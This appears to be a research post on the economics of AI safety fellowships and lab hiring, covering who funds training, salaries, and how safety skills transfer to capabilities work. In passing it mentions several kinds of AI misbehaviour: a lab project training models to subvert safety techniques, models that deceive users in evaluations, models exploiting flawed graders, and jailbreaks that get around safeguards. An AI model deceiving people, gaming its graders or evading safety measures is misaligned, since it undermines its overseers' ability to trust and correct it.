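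A lab that is willing to train some people might still not train one more if a charity trained one fewer. That depends on what limits the lab's own program. If the limit is mentors' time, an Anthropic researcher who supervises a MATS fellow has less time for an Anthropic fellow. Donors are then quite likely covering a stipend and compute that Anthropic would otherwise have paid for, though Anthropic gives up the mentor's time either way. If the fellow's mentor works at a nonprofit, the lab saves money only if it would otherwise have found and trained the fellow itself, which is much less likely.

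When donors pay for training that a lab would otherwise have funded, they may save the lab more than they spend. Anthropic's stipend is roughly $16,700 a month, compared with $6,400 at MATS. Fellows bear some of that difference by accepting a lower stipend, much as Becker would have predicted.

MATS could ask each fellow whether she had turned down a place on a lab's own program. If she had, the lab would have trained her, but it probably gave her place to the next person on its list, so her answer wouldn't show that the lab saved money. To find out whether labs save money, donors would need to compare the number of places on labs' programs, and the amounts labs spend on them, before and after a large change in donor-funded training. If Anthropic added 50 places after MATS lost 50, donors had been paying for training that Anthropic was willing to fund.

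### What a good reference does to the lab's share

If every lab knows the physicist's mentor at MATS, the mentor's reference can change how she and her employer split the return. In the example with 100 hires, the employer kept half the return on its able researchers because rivals couldn't identify them. If a trusted public reference shows that she is able, rivals will offer her what she is worth and her employer will have to match them. She then receives, as pay, the part of the employer's margin that came from its private information. The employer still keeps the part that came from search costs and the small number of labs, so the reference probably only reduces its share.

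Leaving MATS doesn't count against a researcher, because everyone leaves when the program ends. Similarly, leaving a firm for military service didn't count against a German apprentice.

Information about a fellow's ability is often private. An Anthropic researcher who has supervised a fellow for three months knows how she reacts when an experiment fails, while OpenAI has only a letter and a paper to judge her by. Anthropic can make early offers to the fellows it likes best. Other labs may then wonder why it passed over the rest, and offer them less. Becker classed the cost of learning how good an employee is as a firm-specific investment if the firm can keep that information to itself. Here, donors pay for much of the trial period and Anthropic gets the information. A university mentor who writes equally frank letters to every lab gives none of them this advantage.

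*Outplacement, Training, and Recruitment* (Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver, 2019) models what a firm would choose to reveal about the workers it trains. When general training is worthwhile but expensive, the firm may do best to publish everything about the workers who fit badly and nothing about those who fit well. Rivals then can't bid accurately for the workers who fit well, so the firm can pay them less and recover the cost of training. A firm that provided no training would reveal everything. MATS provides training but doesn't need to recover the cost from anyone's wages, so it can be just as open.

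MATS could test some of this with its own records of which fellows had mentors at labs and how mentors and applicants ranked each other. If fellows with mentors outside the labs get more offers or higher starting pay than similar fellows with lab mentors, that would suggest lab mentors are keeping useful information within their labs. The comparison would need care because fellows who want to work at Anthropic probably choose Anthropic mentors and may not apply anywhere else.

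Better public information about trainees' skills could also discourage labs from training people themselves. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that certifying skills can reduce the training that firms pay for, if those firms were able to recover the cost because other firms were unsure of workers' skills. Stevens adds that this matters most when trainees can't pay for their own training. But Anthropic asks its fellows to aim for a public output such as a paper, which helps rivals judge their skills, so it probably isn't relying on private information to recover its $125,000.

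## Does labs' hiring show that safety skills pay commercially?

Frontier labs pay safety researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year. One could argue that profit-seeking firms wouldn't do this unless the work made them money, and that labs will therefore pay for people to learn safety skills. Donors could then leave the training to industry and fund something the market won't provide.

Labs train some people at their own expense, which gives some support to the argument that safety skills pay commercially. But a lab might hire safety researchers for reasons other than revenue, or because they are excellent engineers who would be worth as much to it without safety training. Salaries alone don't show why a lab hired someone, so it helps to look at what the staff work on, what labs ask of applicants, and what the same lab pays for capabilities work.

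### Fellowships that labs pay for

Anthropic announced its fellowship in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a stipend of $2,100 a week. It mainly targeted mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety research. The weekly stipend has since risen to $3,850, but the program now lasts four months, so the total is only about 20% higher than the original $54,600.

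The program has grown much faster than the stipend. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. Its earlier figure of over 40% counted job offers, which some people turn down, so the lower number doesn't show that the hiring rate has fallen.

At the roughly $125,000 per fellow estimated above for stipend and compute, 200 fellows would have cost Anthropic about $25 million in under two years. MATS received about $20.9 million in 2025 alone, so Anthropic has been training people on nearly the same scale as the largest donor-funded program. Its spending is probably the best evidence that labs will pay for training. If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic spends about $360,000 on fellowships for each person it gains, which is roughly a year's salary. That would be a lot to pay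 for recruitment alone, but Anthropic also gets four months of research from every fellow. One fellow's method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's deployed models.

The fellowship now covers more than safety. In September 2026, the careers office at the University of Southern California's engineering school listed five tracks (USC Viterbi, 2026): safety, security, reinforcement learning, machine learning systems and performance, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Fellows on that track may build training environments that make Claude better at tasks in their own field, or environments for safety-related tasks. Anthropic describes some fellows' projects as "capabilities-focused" and supports those fellows directly, while Constellation supports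 the fellows working on safety and security. For the January 2027 cohort, the reinforcement learning and machine learning systems tracks have their own notice, reproduced in WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*. The stipend is the same as on the safety track.

Anthropic has evidently found that a few months of mentored research is a good way to identify and train people for several kinds of work, so the growth of its program is only partly evidence of demand for safety skills.

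In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a newer program, a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring, and are each expected to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation, but have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI, too, will pay to train people whether or not they work on safety. It has run a general six-month residency for people moving into AI research from fields such as physics and neuroscience. The grants directory Granted AI lists the pay as $210,000, though it's unclear whether that is an annual rate.

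### Safety and capabilities pay at the same lab

Anthropic advertises higher pay for reinforcement learning than for alignment. The range is $350,000 to $500,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and $500,000 to $850,000 in its *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)*. Anthropic still advertised these ranges in the summer of 2026, in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026). The range for the pretraining job in Anthropic's *Research Engineer* is $350,000 to $850,000.

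OpenAI has no such gap. The best-paid of four comparable jobs there is a safety job, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. The misalignment researcher job has the same pay range as a capabilities job, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*. The range for *Researcher, Alignment Science* has the same maximum but a lower minimum.

| Lab | Job | Main aim | Advertised salary |
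|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | Capabilities | $500,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment science | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |

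The gap between Anthropic's pay for reinforcement learning and alignment roles seems to have widened. In earlier notices, it offered $315,000 to $340,000 for alignment and $280,000 to $425,000 for reinforcement learning. The midpoint for reinforcement learning was 8% higher in those notices and is now 59% higher.

But that comparison may not mean much. Anthropic's 2024 notice for an alignment job, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, advertised $280,000 to $600,000, a range with a higher midpoint than today's. Pay ranges depend on how many seniority levels a lab combines in one notice, and they leave out equity. OpenAI's reasoning notice may also be older than its agent safety one, since the achievements it lists are the o1 and o3 models.

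The salaries show that both labs value the people they hire for safety, but not how much of that value comes from safety training.

### Making the product reliable

If safety researchers earn their salaries by making models more reliable, they should work mostly on faults that customers run into, and closely with the teams that train and ship models. Their pay should be close to that of other people who improve the product, and their numbers should grow with sales.

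OpenAI's jobs fit this fairly well. Its alignment scientists work on getting models to follow instructions, admit mistakes and hallucinate (make things up) less, and they put the methods that work into deployed models. The agent safety team turns real incidents into training data and tries to reduce harmful actions without making agents less useful. A company whose agents might delete a customer's files would want this done even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk.

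Anthropic's alignment job fits the commercial explanation less well. It focuses on risks from powerful future systems. One suggested project is to train models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques, and the team also studies whether models have moral status. Few customers would pay extra for this work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had any product, so sales can't explain why it first hired one.

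The size of a lab's safety team is weak evidence of whether safety skills pay commercially. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, but the whole company has also grown, to more than 5,000 people. A rising share of safety staff among researchers would suggest that the lab wanted something specific from them, while a constant share could mean only that every team was growing.

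### Regulators and public opinion

A lab that hired safety staff to satisfy the law would mostly want people who could run the required tests and document the results. It would hire most of them shortly before new rules took effect, and labs under the same rules would have similar teams. It would have little reason to pay for research that no rule required.

*OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) reports that governments are putting more pressure on labs to show that their systems are safe. Some of Anthropic's alignment work would help with this, such as assessing models before release and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But Anthropic ties much of this work to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and the rest of the job is largely exploratory research. Government pressure probably explains some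 testing and documentation jobs but little of the other hiring.

Anthropic has also chosen to be a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the resulting legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty makes "profit-seeking firm" an incomplete description of Anthropic, but it is too broad to determine how many safety researchers the company employs.

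If labs hired safety researchers to improve their reputation, they would favor work that outsiders can see, announce it when they needed good publicity, give the researchers little influence over products, and cut the teams when attention moved on. OpenAI's fellowship has some of these features. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation into how OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams. In 2023, OpenAI had promised one of them, the superalignment team, 20% of its compute over four years. Waters adds that fellows on such programs typically have no direct say over product releases, and that OpenAI didn't explain how it would use their findings.

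Still, a five-month program with a host organization takes more than a morning to set up. Questions from reporters would have warned OpenAI that the article was coming, and it could have chosen the day of the announcement, but it must have planned the program earlier. Reputation also does little to explain the agent safety job, which pays up to $500,000 for work that the public will mostly never hear about.

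### Recruitment and sincere concern

A safety team can also help a lab recruit and keep people on other teams. A lab that has a safety team for this reason would probably mention safety to applicants for every job, let its best-known safety researchers publish, and employ more safety researchers than its products need. It wouldn't have to pay every safety researcher as much as a capabilities researcher.

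Anthropic wants even its reinforcement learning engineers to be committed to safe AI, and it asks them to explain why they want to work there. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* argues that once every lab can pay millions, labs can compete for staff only by offering a sense of mission. It also reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter warning that AI development could get out of control, so a lab that gave up on safety might well lose capabilities staff too. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that new hires are coming for the money. If they are, having a safety team helps recruitment less than it once did.

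This kind of commercial value comes much more from having a respected safety team than from adding one more trained person to it. A single famous researcher may attract more engineers than ten recent fellows. A lab could therefore gain a lot from its safety team's reputation and still have little reason to pay for more training.

A lab may also hire safety researchers simply because its leaders are worried about AI. If so, they would fund safety work with no obvious return, start it before they had customers, and be glad when people they had trained took safety jobs elsewhere. They might also pay safety researchers less than capabilities researchers, because some researchers accept less for work they believe in.

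Anthropic's record fits this. Former employees told Nolan that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership wasn't taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company says it has helped many fellows into safety work at other organizations. The lower pay for alignment is harder to interpret. It could mean that alignment researchers care enough about the work to accept lower pay, or that Anthropic values their work less than reinforcement learning.

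Some evidence points the other way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That is fair criticism, but a company about to sell shares has a reason to sound ordinary, so the filing is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants AI companies to compete on safety. If that works, a lab will often have both safety and commercial reasons to hire the same person, and we won't be able to tell from her salary which mattered.

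If labs hire safety researchers out of sincere concern about safety, high pay doesn't show that the researchers' skills are commercially valuable. Even then, donors may not be needed, because a worried lab might pay for training that earned it nothing. But donors who left the training to labs would be relying on the priorities of a few executives, which can change more quickly than the market for a skill.

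### Good engineers, with or without the training

Labs may simply want strong engineers and assign some of them to safety. If so, they would pay similar amounts for safety and other engineering work, ask for little or no safety background, and let people move easily between the two.

OpenAI tells applicants for the agent safety job that they don't need prior safety or alignment experience. It welcomes people who have only recently realized that the subject matters, if they are strong in research engineering or a similar field. Anthropic's alignment team wants significant engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with safety research. According to its notice for the November 2026 fellowship, Anthropic considered applicants for all five tracks by default because it expected the skills to overlap a lot.

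The pay gap at Anthropic is the main problem with this explanation. If the same engineers could do either job and didn't mind which, Anthropic would have to pay alignment staff about as much as reinforcement learning staff, or they would switch to reinforcement learning. Perhaps alignment staff prefer their work enough to stay for less pay. Reinforcement learning experience may also be scarcer, since Anthropic looks for industry experience in machine learning research for that job but not for the alignment one.

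Even so, this explanation weakens the commercial argument more than any of the others. If OpenAI will pay $500,000 to an engineer who has never studied safety, the salary is no evidence that OpenAI values a safety course. A fellowship may still make someone a good enough engineer to be hired, but then the lab is mostly paying for general research skills.

OpenAI's jobs seem to reflect mostly a need for reliability work and good engineers. Anthropic's are hard to explain without also assuming that the lab has some sincere concern about safety, or believes that safety work attracts other staff. But job notices are partly advertising, and a lab that wants idealistic applicants will describe the work in idealistic terms.

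### Why high demand doesn't mean enough training

Even if safety skills make money for labs, donors couldn't conclude that labs would pay for as much training as donors want. Salaries show that labs value the researchers they have already hired, but donors need to know how much labs would value one more.

Suppose a lab can hire safety researchers at $425,000 a year, the midpoint of Anthropic's alignment salary range. The first is worth $1.2 million a year to the lab, the second $900,000, the third $600,000, the fourth $450,000 and the fifth $300,000. The lab hires four, who are worth $787,500 each on average, nearly twice their pay. It won't hire a fifth at that salary, let alone pay to train her. If her work would also prevent $400,000 a year of expected harm to people outside the lab, it would be worth $700,000 in total, so it would make sense for somebody else to pay for it.

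The size of that shortfall depends on the kind of research. A lab gets much of the benefit from a method that reduces hallucinations in its own model, because customers will pay for greater accuracy. It gets much less of the benefit from a published method for detecting hidden aims in any company's model. Labs do some of the second kind, and Anthropic's fellows publish a good deal of it, but a lab that cared only about profit would do too little.

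Labs also choose what their fellows work on. Anthropic's fellows develop projects that its researchers pitch, in line with the company's research priorities. That is reasonable for a company's fellowship, but it's unlikely to produce many people whose job is to check Anthropic's safety claims or to advise a government on when to stop it from releasing a model. Donors who want such people can't rely on labs to train them, however much labs pay their own safety staff.

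A lab can pay researchers well and still leave their training to others, as the economics above suggests. Even labs that run fellowships tend to pick people who are already promising, after donors or universities have paid for their earlier training.

The commercial argument has some force for a strong engineer who wants to do alignment research on Anthropic's agenda at Anthropic and could get a place on its fellowship. A donor who wanted to spend less could reasonably cut funding for people like her first and keep funding those whose work no lab has much reason to support.

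## Can skills learned in safety fellowships be used for capabilities and product work?

OpenAI hires engineers who have never studied safety to do safety work. If people can move into safety that easily, some of them can presumably move out too. A fellow's usefulness to a capabilities or product team depends on what she learned. Reinforcement learning skills transfer almost unchanged, but understanding the arguments about AI risk well is little help to a team that trains models to write code.

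Most of the syllabus at ARENA, a London bootcamp, would fit into a course for capabilities engineers. Its latest course, scheduled for October 5 to November 6, 2026, starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch and study what happens inside such models. After that, they spend a week each on reinforcement learning, testing models and a project of their own. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply to both safety and capabilities work, so it selects people who seem likely to choose safety.

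The 26 people who finished the previous course, in June 2026, rated their confidence before and after the course. They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Subject (one week each) | Confidence before, out of 10 | Confidence after | Weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
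| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

People filled in the second survey on the last day of a course they had enjoyed, so the ratings probably flatter the teaching.

MATS teaches less and expects fellows to arrive with more skills. Those on its empirical track, the largest, should already be able to design and run experiments on language models (MATS). In early 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 27% of the current program was on evaluations, 26% on interpretability, and 18% on overseeing and controlling models. The rest was on agency, governance and security.

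### Engineering and reinforcement learning

A capabilities team could immediately use a fellow's machine learning engineering skills, for example to write training code or find out why a run failed. A product team could have her build agents, another skill ARENA teaches. She would still lack experience with models that run across thousands of chips and with a codebase that hundreds of other people are changing.

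Reinforcement learning transfers even more readily because the method doesn't depend on what the trainer wants. In GRPO, one of the algorithms on ARENA's syllabus, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader gives each a reward *r*. The advantage of each answer is

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. The grader might reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know something, or for writing code that passes its tests. The rest of the program is the same.

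A fellow who has done this with a small model hasn't had to keep a very large training run stable or supply it with thousands of tasks that the model can't cheat on.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the usual example of a safety method that became a commercial one. Researchers meant it to steer models, but it also made the models useful enough to sell. Kidd concluded in the same interview that "all safety work is capabilities work", which seems too strong. One MATS stream for autumn 2026 covers stockpiles of protective equipment against engineered pathogens (MATS), and that work seems unlikely to improve a chatbot.

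### Tests that become training environments

An evaluation gives a model a task and scores the result. If a developer uses the score as a reward, the evaluation becomes a training environment. A fellow who has learned to design evaluations could therefore help a product team check a coding agent before release, or help a capabilities team make the tasks that the agent trains on.

There is a market for building environments to train and test AI agents. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company, which builds environments for both purposes, had investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Two days later, Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor, an AI data company, was buying Deeptune to build training environments.

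To build training tasks, a fellow who has designed safety evaluations would mostly need to produce many more tasks and learn the subject they cover. A few dozen careful scenarios may be enough to show that a model sometimes deceives its users, but training may take thousands of varied tasks. The graders also have to be much more reliable. A small flaw that only slightly distorts a test can ruin a training run, because the model learns to exploit it.

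ARENA's participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, the shortest time for any subject. So donor-funded training saves beginners the least time on evaluations, which is perhaps the skill with the clearest market outside the labs. Some participants wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including baselines and statistical significance, and that probably takes much longer to learn.

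### Interpretability and threat modeling

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its output from the numbers inside it. A basic tool is the linear probe, which multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results to estimate, say, whether a statement is false. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples. A product team could use a probe to monitor for misuse or made-up answers with little extra computation.

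In 2026 ARENA added exercises on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to character traits. Participants also learn to cap the model's activity along one such direction, which can stop an assistant from drifting out of character without making it less capable. Any company that sells a chatbot could use this technique. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists a winter 2027 stream on character training, a skill with an equally clear commercial use.

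Capabilities teams have less use for interpretability. It may show why a model makes a mistake, but someone still has to use that finding to improve training. One ARENA participant asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities.

Threat modeling means working out who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and where someone could interrupt them. A product team could use it to decide which actions an agent must ask permission for, though a newcomer would lack the company's records of past incidents and wouldn't know how customers use the product. Threat modeling is also valuable to a lab's security staff. MATS's systems security track covers part of their work, protecting model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a rival might want to steal. Threat modeling is of little use to a team that only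 wants a stronger model.

### Judgment and knowledge of the field

Any research team would want people with research judgment, often called taste, which is the ability to choose promising experiments and drop bad ones early. But fellows develop their judgment on fairly small experiments, even with MATS's compute budget. Capabilities researchers have to guess which improvements in a small model will still work in a much larger one, and fellows get little practice at that.

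Fellows also learn which risks safety researchers worry about, who is working on them and what has already failed. MATS wants people on its empirical track to be able to explain how their work reduces risk, not just whether it will get published. A product team might use this knowledge to write safety documents or to recruit, but it would not be enough to build the product. Much of the work on MATS's theory track is also hard to use commercially, because it aims at lasting conceptual progress instead of results on today's models (MATS). The mathematical ability it requires, however, would be useful almost anywhere.

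Mentors can consider transfer to capabilities work when they choose research topics. One MATS stream tries to make models better at conceptual questions that have no clear right answer. Its mentors chose these questions partly because AI companies already work on coding and some kinds of forecasting, and the companies' usual training probably won't help much with conceptual questions. This choice makes the fellows' results overlap less with labs' work, but it reduces the overlap in skills much less, because fellows still learn how to improve models.

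### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety companies and government bodies. MATS presents the findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it drew the governance findings from fewer interviews.

Labs separate safety research from putting safety methods into production. A researcher might find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests. An engineer then has to build it into the product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this production work outside a frontier lab, and it usually requires years of industry experience. Labs mostly fill these production jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.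 They will consider outside fellows for safety research, particularly those with expertise in an area such as evaluations or a strong commitment to safety.

This suggests that a typical fellow isn't ready for product work at a lab, even if she knows the relevant machine learning. The main skill she lacks is senior-level software engineering.

Interviewees wanted programs to fill part of that gap by training fellows to navigate large codebases and write code suited to its purpose, whether that is a quick experiment or something that has to last. MATS suggests giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large model codebase, where they would submit changes for others to review, much as they would at a company. This would make fellows more useful to safety nonprofits as well as labs, but donors would also be paying to teach the skills that fellows now lack for product jobs.

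The interviewees also complained of a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Organizations with money still turned candidates away because they could take only people who needed little supervision, though some larger ones had spare capacity but were limited by internal headcount caps. The best evidence about a candidate comes from having worked with her, or from a reference by someone whose standards the employer knows. Some interviewees thought three-month projects were too short to show whether a fellow could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Interviewees also suggested standard evaluations from mentors, placements in real policy work, and broader teaching about AI strategy.

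Interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical execution within two to five years. They said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools because they could recognize and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organizations still preferred researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But a majority expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. They also wanted more people who could manage research and coordinate projects.

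If they're right, the plain engineering taught in a course like ARENA will become less valuable to both capabilities and safety teams. Judgment will matter more, and it transfers well between safety and capabilities work. ARENA used to tell people to do the exercises without AI help, but the new material's author now leans toward letting more of them use it to finish faster.

These forecasts deserve some caution. When a reader asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but had the impression that the main categories still worked. MATS also trains the kind of people it was asking about. But its finding that labs fill production jobs internally is more believable because it is unflattering to the program.

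### Did fellows already have these skills?

In 2023, critics said programs like MATS were drawing people into AI who would then advance capabilities. MATS replied that its median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. It believed most would have worked in AI anyway. It also paid much less than an industry internship and required some knowledge of AI safety, which should have deterred anyone who only wanted the technical training.

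This is a good reply for people on the empirical track, who must show their ability to get in. It may have weakened a little since 2023, because Kidd said in early 2026 that about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree, though he described some of them as already excellent engineers.

The reply also limits what MATS can take credit for. If fellows already have the engineering skills when they arrive, donors haven't given those skills to either the labs or the safety field. The fellowship would then contribute mostly judgment, direction, contacts and a trusted reference.

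It fits ARENA less well. Participants need to code well in Python before they start, but several came from fields such as epidemiology and particle physics, and only four of the 26 had worked as software engineers for more than a year. On average, they thought it would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn alone what the course covered in five. At a salary of $425,000, the 4.6 weeks saved are worth about $38,000 to an employer that would otherwise have paid someone to study. Six participants had confirmed full-time safety jobs before the course began. If any of those jobs were at a frontier lab, the course subsidized that lab fairly directly. But one participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, so some people may not have learned it without the course.

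### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Transferable skills are a problem for donors only if the people they fund move to capabilities or product work. At the end of the course, 25 of ARENA's 26 participants had safety jobs or planned to seek them, and the other planned to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. Those plans may have changed. Still, the available counts suggest that at most about one in ten MATS alumni does capabilities work, although many more have the skills to do it.

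The founders of Mechanize are a well-documented example of people who moved into capabilities work. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to Fortune. In April 2025 the three announced a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data so that AI could learn to do people's jobs. Its first target was software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

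In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave their reasons for founding the company. They thought most of the value of AI would come from automating ordinary work, and that models were still too unreliable and too poor at long tasks to do it. They saw an enormous market, since workers worldwide earn around $60 trillion a year. They also expected full automation to bring abundance and much higher living standards, and wanted that to happen as soon as possible.

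Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, which assumes he had shared her aims. Epoch's forecasts and benchmarks were useful both to people who wanted to slow AI down and to those who wanted to speed it up. Critics and defenders of the move disagreed about whether Epoch had ever been a safety organization. If the founders believed what they wrote, they were acting on their views rather than giving up safety for money, though they stood to make a lot of it.

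Mechanize's founders had studied what AI could and couldn't do while at Epoch, then set out to build tasks that would train it to do more. The skills involved are close to those taught in ARENA's weeks on evaluations and reinforcement learning. The case shows that donor-funded work on measuring AI can prepare people to improve it. It doesn't show that fellowships turn safety researchers into capabilities founders, because Epoch was the founders' employer, not a training program.

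Open Philanthropy isn't among the investors Mechanize named, and it did get several years of public research from Epoch. A donor who wanted to avoid funding a future Mechanize would probably learn more by asking people what they think about AI risk than by examining their skills. Barnett, at least, had been open about his doubts before the company existed.

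## What can safety-trained staff achieve inside a lab?

Most fellows who join frontier labs seem to do safety work there, so the value of training them depends a lot on what that work achieves. They can study models that outsiders can't, and some of their methods end up in released products. They also have some influence over releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model after its researchers raised concerns. There is much less evidence that safety staff can make a lab act against its commercial interests.

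Much of the case for joining comes from people with a stake in it. In 2024, MATS asked one cohort which employers interested them, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. A reader who worked in AI policy asked whether training people for the labs was the best use of the program. Kidd replied that 44% of those fellows worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, and that labs had leading teams in both areas. The reader suspected that some fellows had picked those topics because they wanted to work at a lab.

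Kidd also defended the outcome. MATS wanted labs to have bigger safety teams whose members had more research experience and more concern about risk, and he thought the program helped. Neel Nanda, who called himself "obviously pretty biased" as a Google DeepMind employee, thought it extremely important for whoever builds human-level AI to have an excellent alignment team. He agreed that it would be bad if fellows were going to capabilities teams.

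### Models and compute that outsiders lack

Some safety research is hard to do outside a lab. For example, testing whether an unreleased model can break into computer systems requires access to the model, which outsiders have only if the lab allows it. One researcher, who gathered arguments on both sides before joining a lab's safety team, said that labs can easily pay for contractors and large experiments. Interpretability in particular was starting to need more compute.

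The same researcher pointed out that labs tend to do the research that needs their resources, which leaves out highly theoretical work. Most of the promising research agendas started outside the labs. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, for example, and labs took it up later. A junior employee usually speeds up somebody else's agenda, whereas a doctoral student has more freedom to try something odd.

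Access is therefore worth most to a fellow whose project can't be done on public models. Its value to everyone else depends on what the lab lets her publish, because a method she can't publish helps only her employer's models. Rules differ even within one company. According to the same researcher, Anthropic's interpretability team generally didn't collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment science team collaborated with them more.

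### Getting a method into a product

An outside researcher with a good idea has to hope that somebody at a lab reads it, is persuaded and changes what the lab does. A researcher inside the lab has a manager whose job includes persuading the right people. This advantage grows if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because outside ideas then have less time to spread. Labs can adopt inside ideas quickly, as Anthropic did when it made a fellow's jailbreak defense part of its protections.

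Critics object that safety work overlaps too much with product work. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that alignment techniques help companies turn general AI systems into products. He also thinks that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities. Another writer, who always advises software engineers against working at frontier labs, similarly argues that developers can train on evaluations.

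80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. One reason, from an expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, is that aligning a language model makes it more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world. The expert sees that understanding as a main source of misalignment risk.

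That is a decent answer to worries about what one model can do, but a weaker one to worries about money, because a more useful model attracts investment that pays for the next one. It would take a separate calculation to work out how much of this harm would cancel the benefit of a safety researcher's work.

### Hiring, and who judges a fellow's motives

Kidd thinks MATS improves labs' hiring, because a senior researcher who supervises a fellow for months learns how able the fellow is and how much the fellow cares about reducing risk. He would prefer that even capabilities teams include people who care about risk, though he weighs this against how much MATS improved their research skills. One alumnus who joined a capabilities team moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

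This argument depends on mentors being able to judge motives. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk on a scale of 1 to 10. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by reducing AI risk but might switch focus entirely if that became too inconvenient. The median rating was 8, and 85% of fellows got at least 6.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, didn't find this reassuring, because many of the mentors worked at labs or closely with them. He argued that if the worry is that fellows want lab jobs for the prestige, people who chose the same path are poor judges of it. He was concerned that lab researchers' jobs depend on not believing that the work is harmful, though he didn't claim that they were indifferent to their effect on the world.

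Kidd replied that the average rating was 7.3 from lab mentors and 8.0 from other mentors. Lab mentors had supervised 63% of the fellows rated 5 or lower but only 27% of those rated 6 or higher. For every 100 fellows, that works out to about 32 with lab mentors, of whom 9 (nearly 30%) were rated 5 or lower, and 68 with other mentors, of whom 6 (under 10%) were.

Kidd thought lab mentors were stricter or had less committed fellows, and probably both. Habryka thought the second explanation was much more likely. He guessed that properly adjusting for fellows' commitment would show lab mentors to be somewhat worse judges. He added that the whole applicant pool leaned toward people who would want to work at labs, partly because funders had favored research that labs could do.

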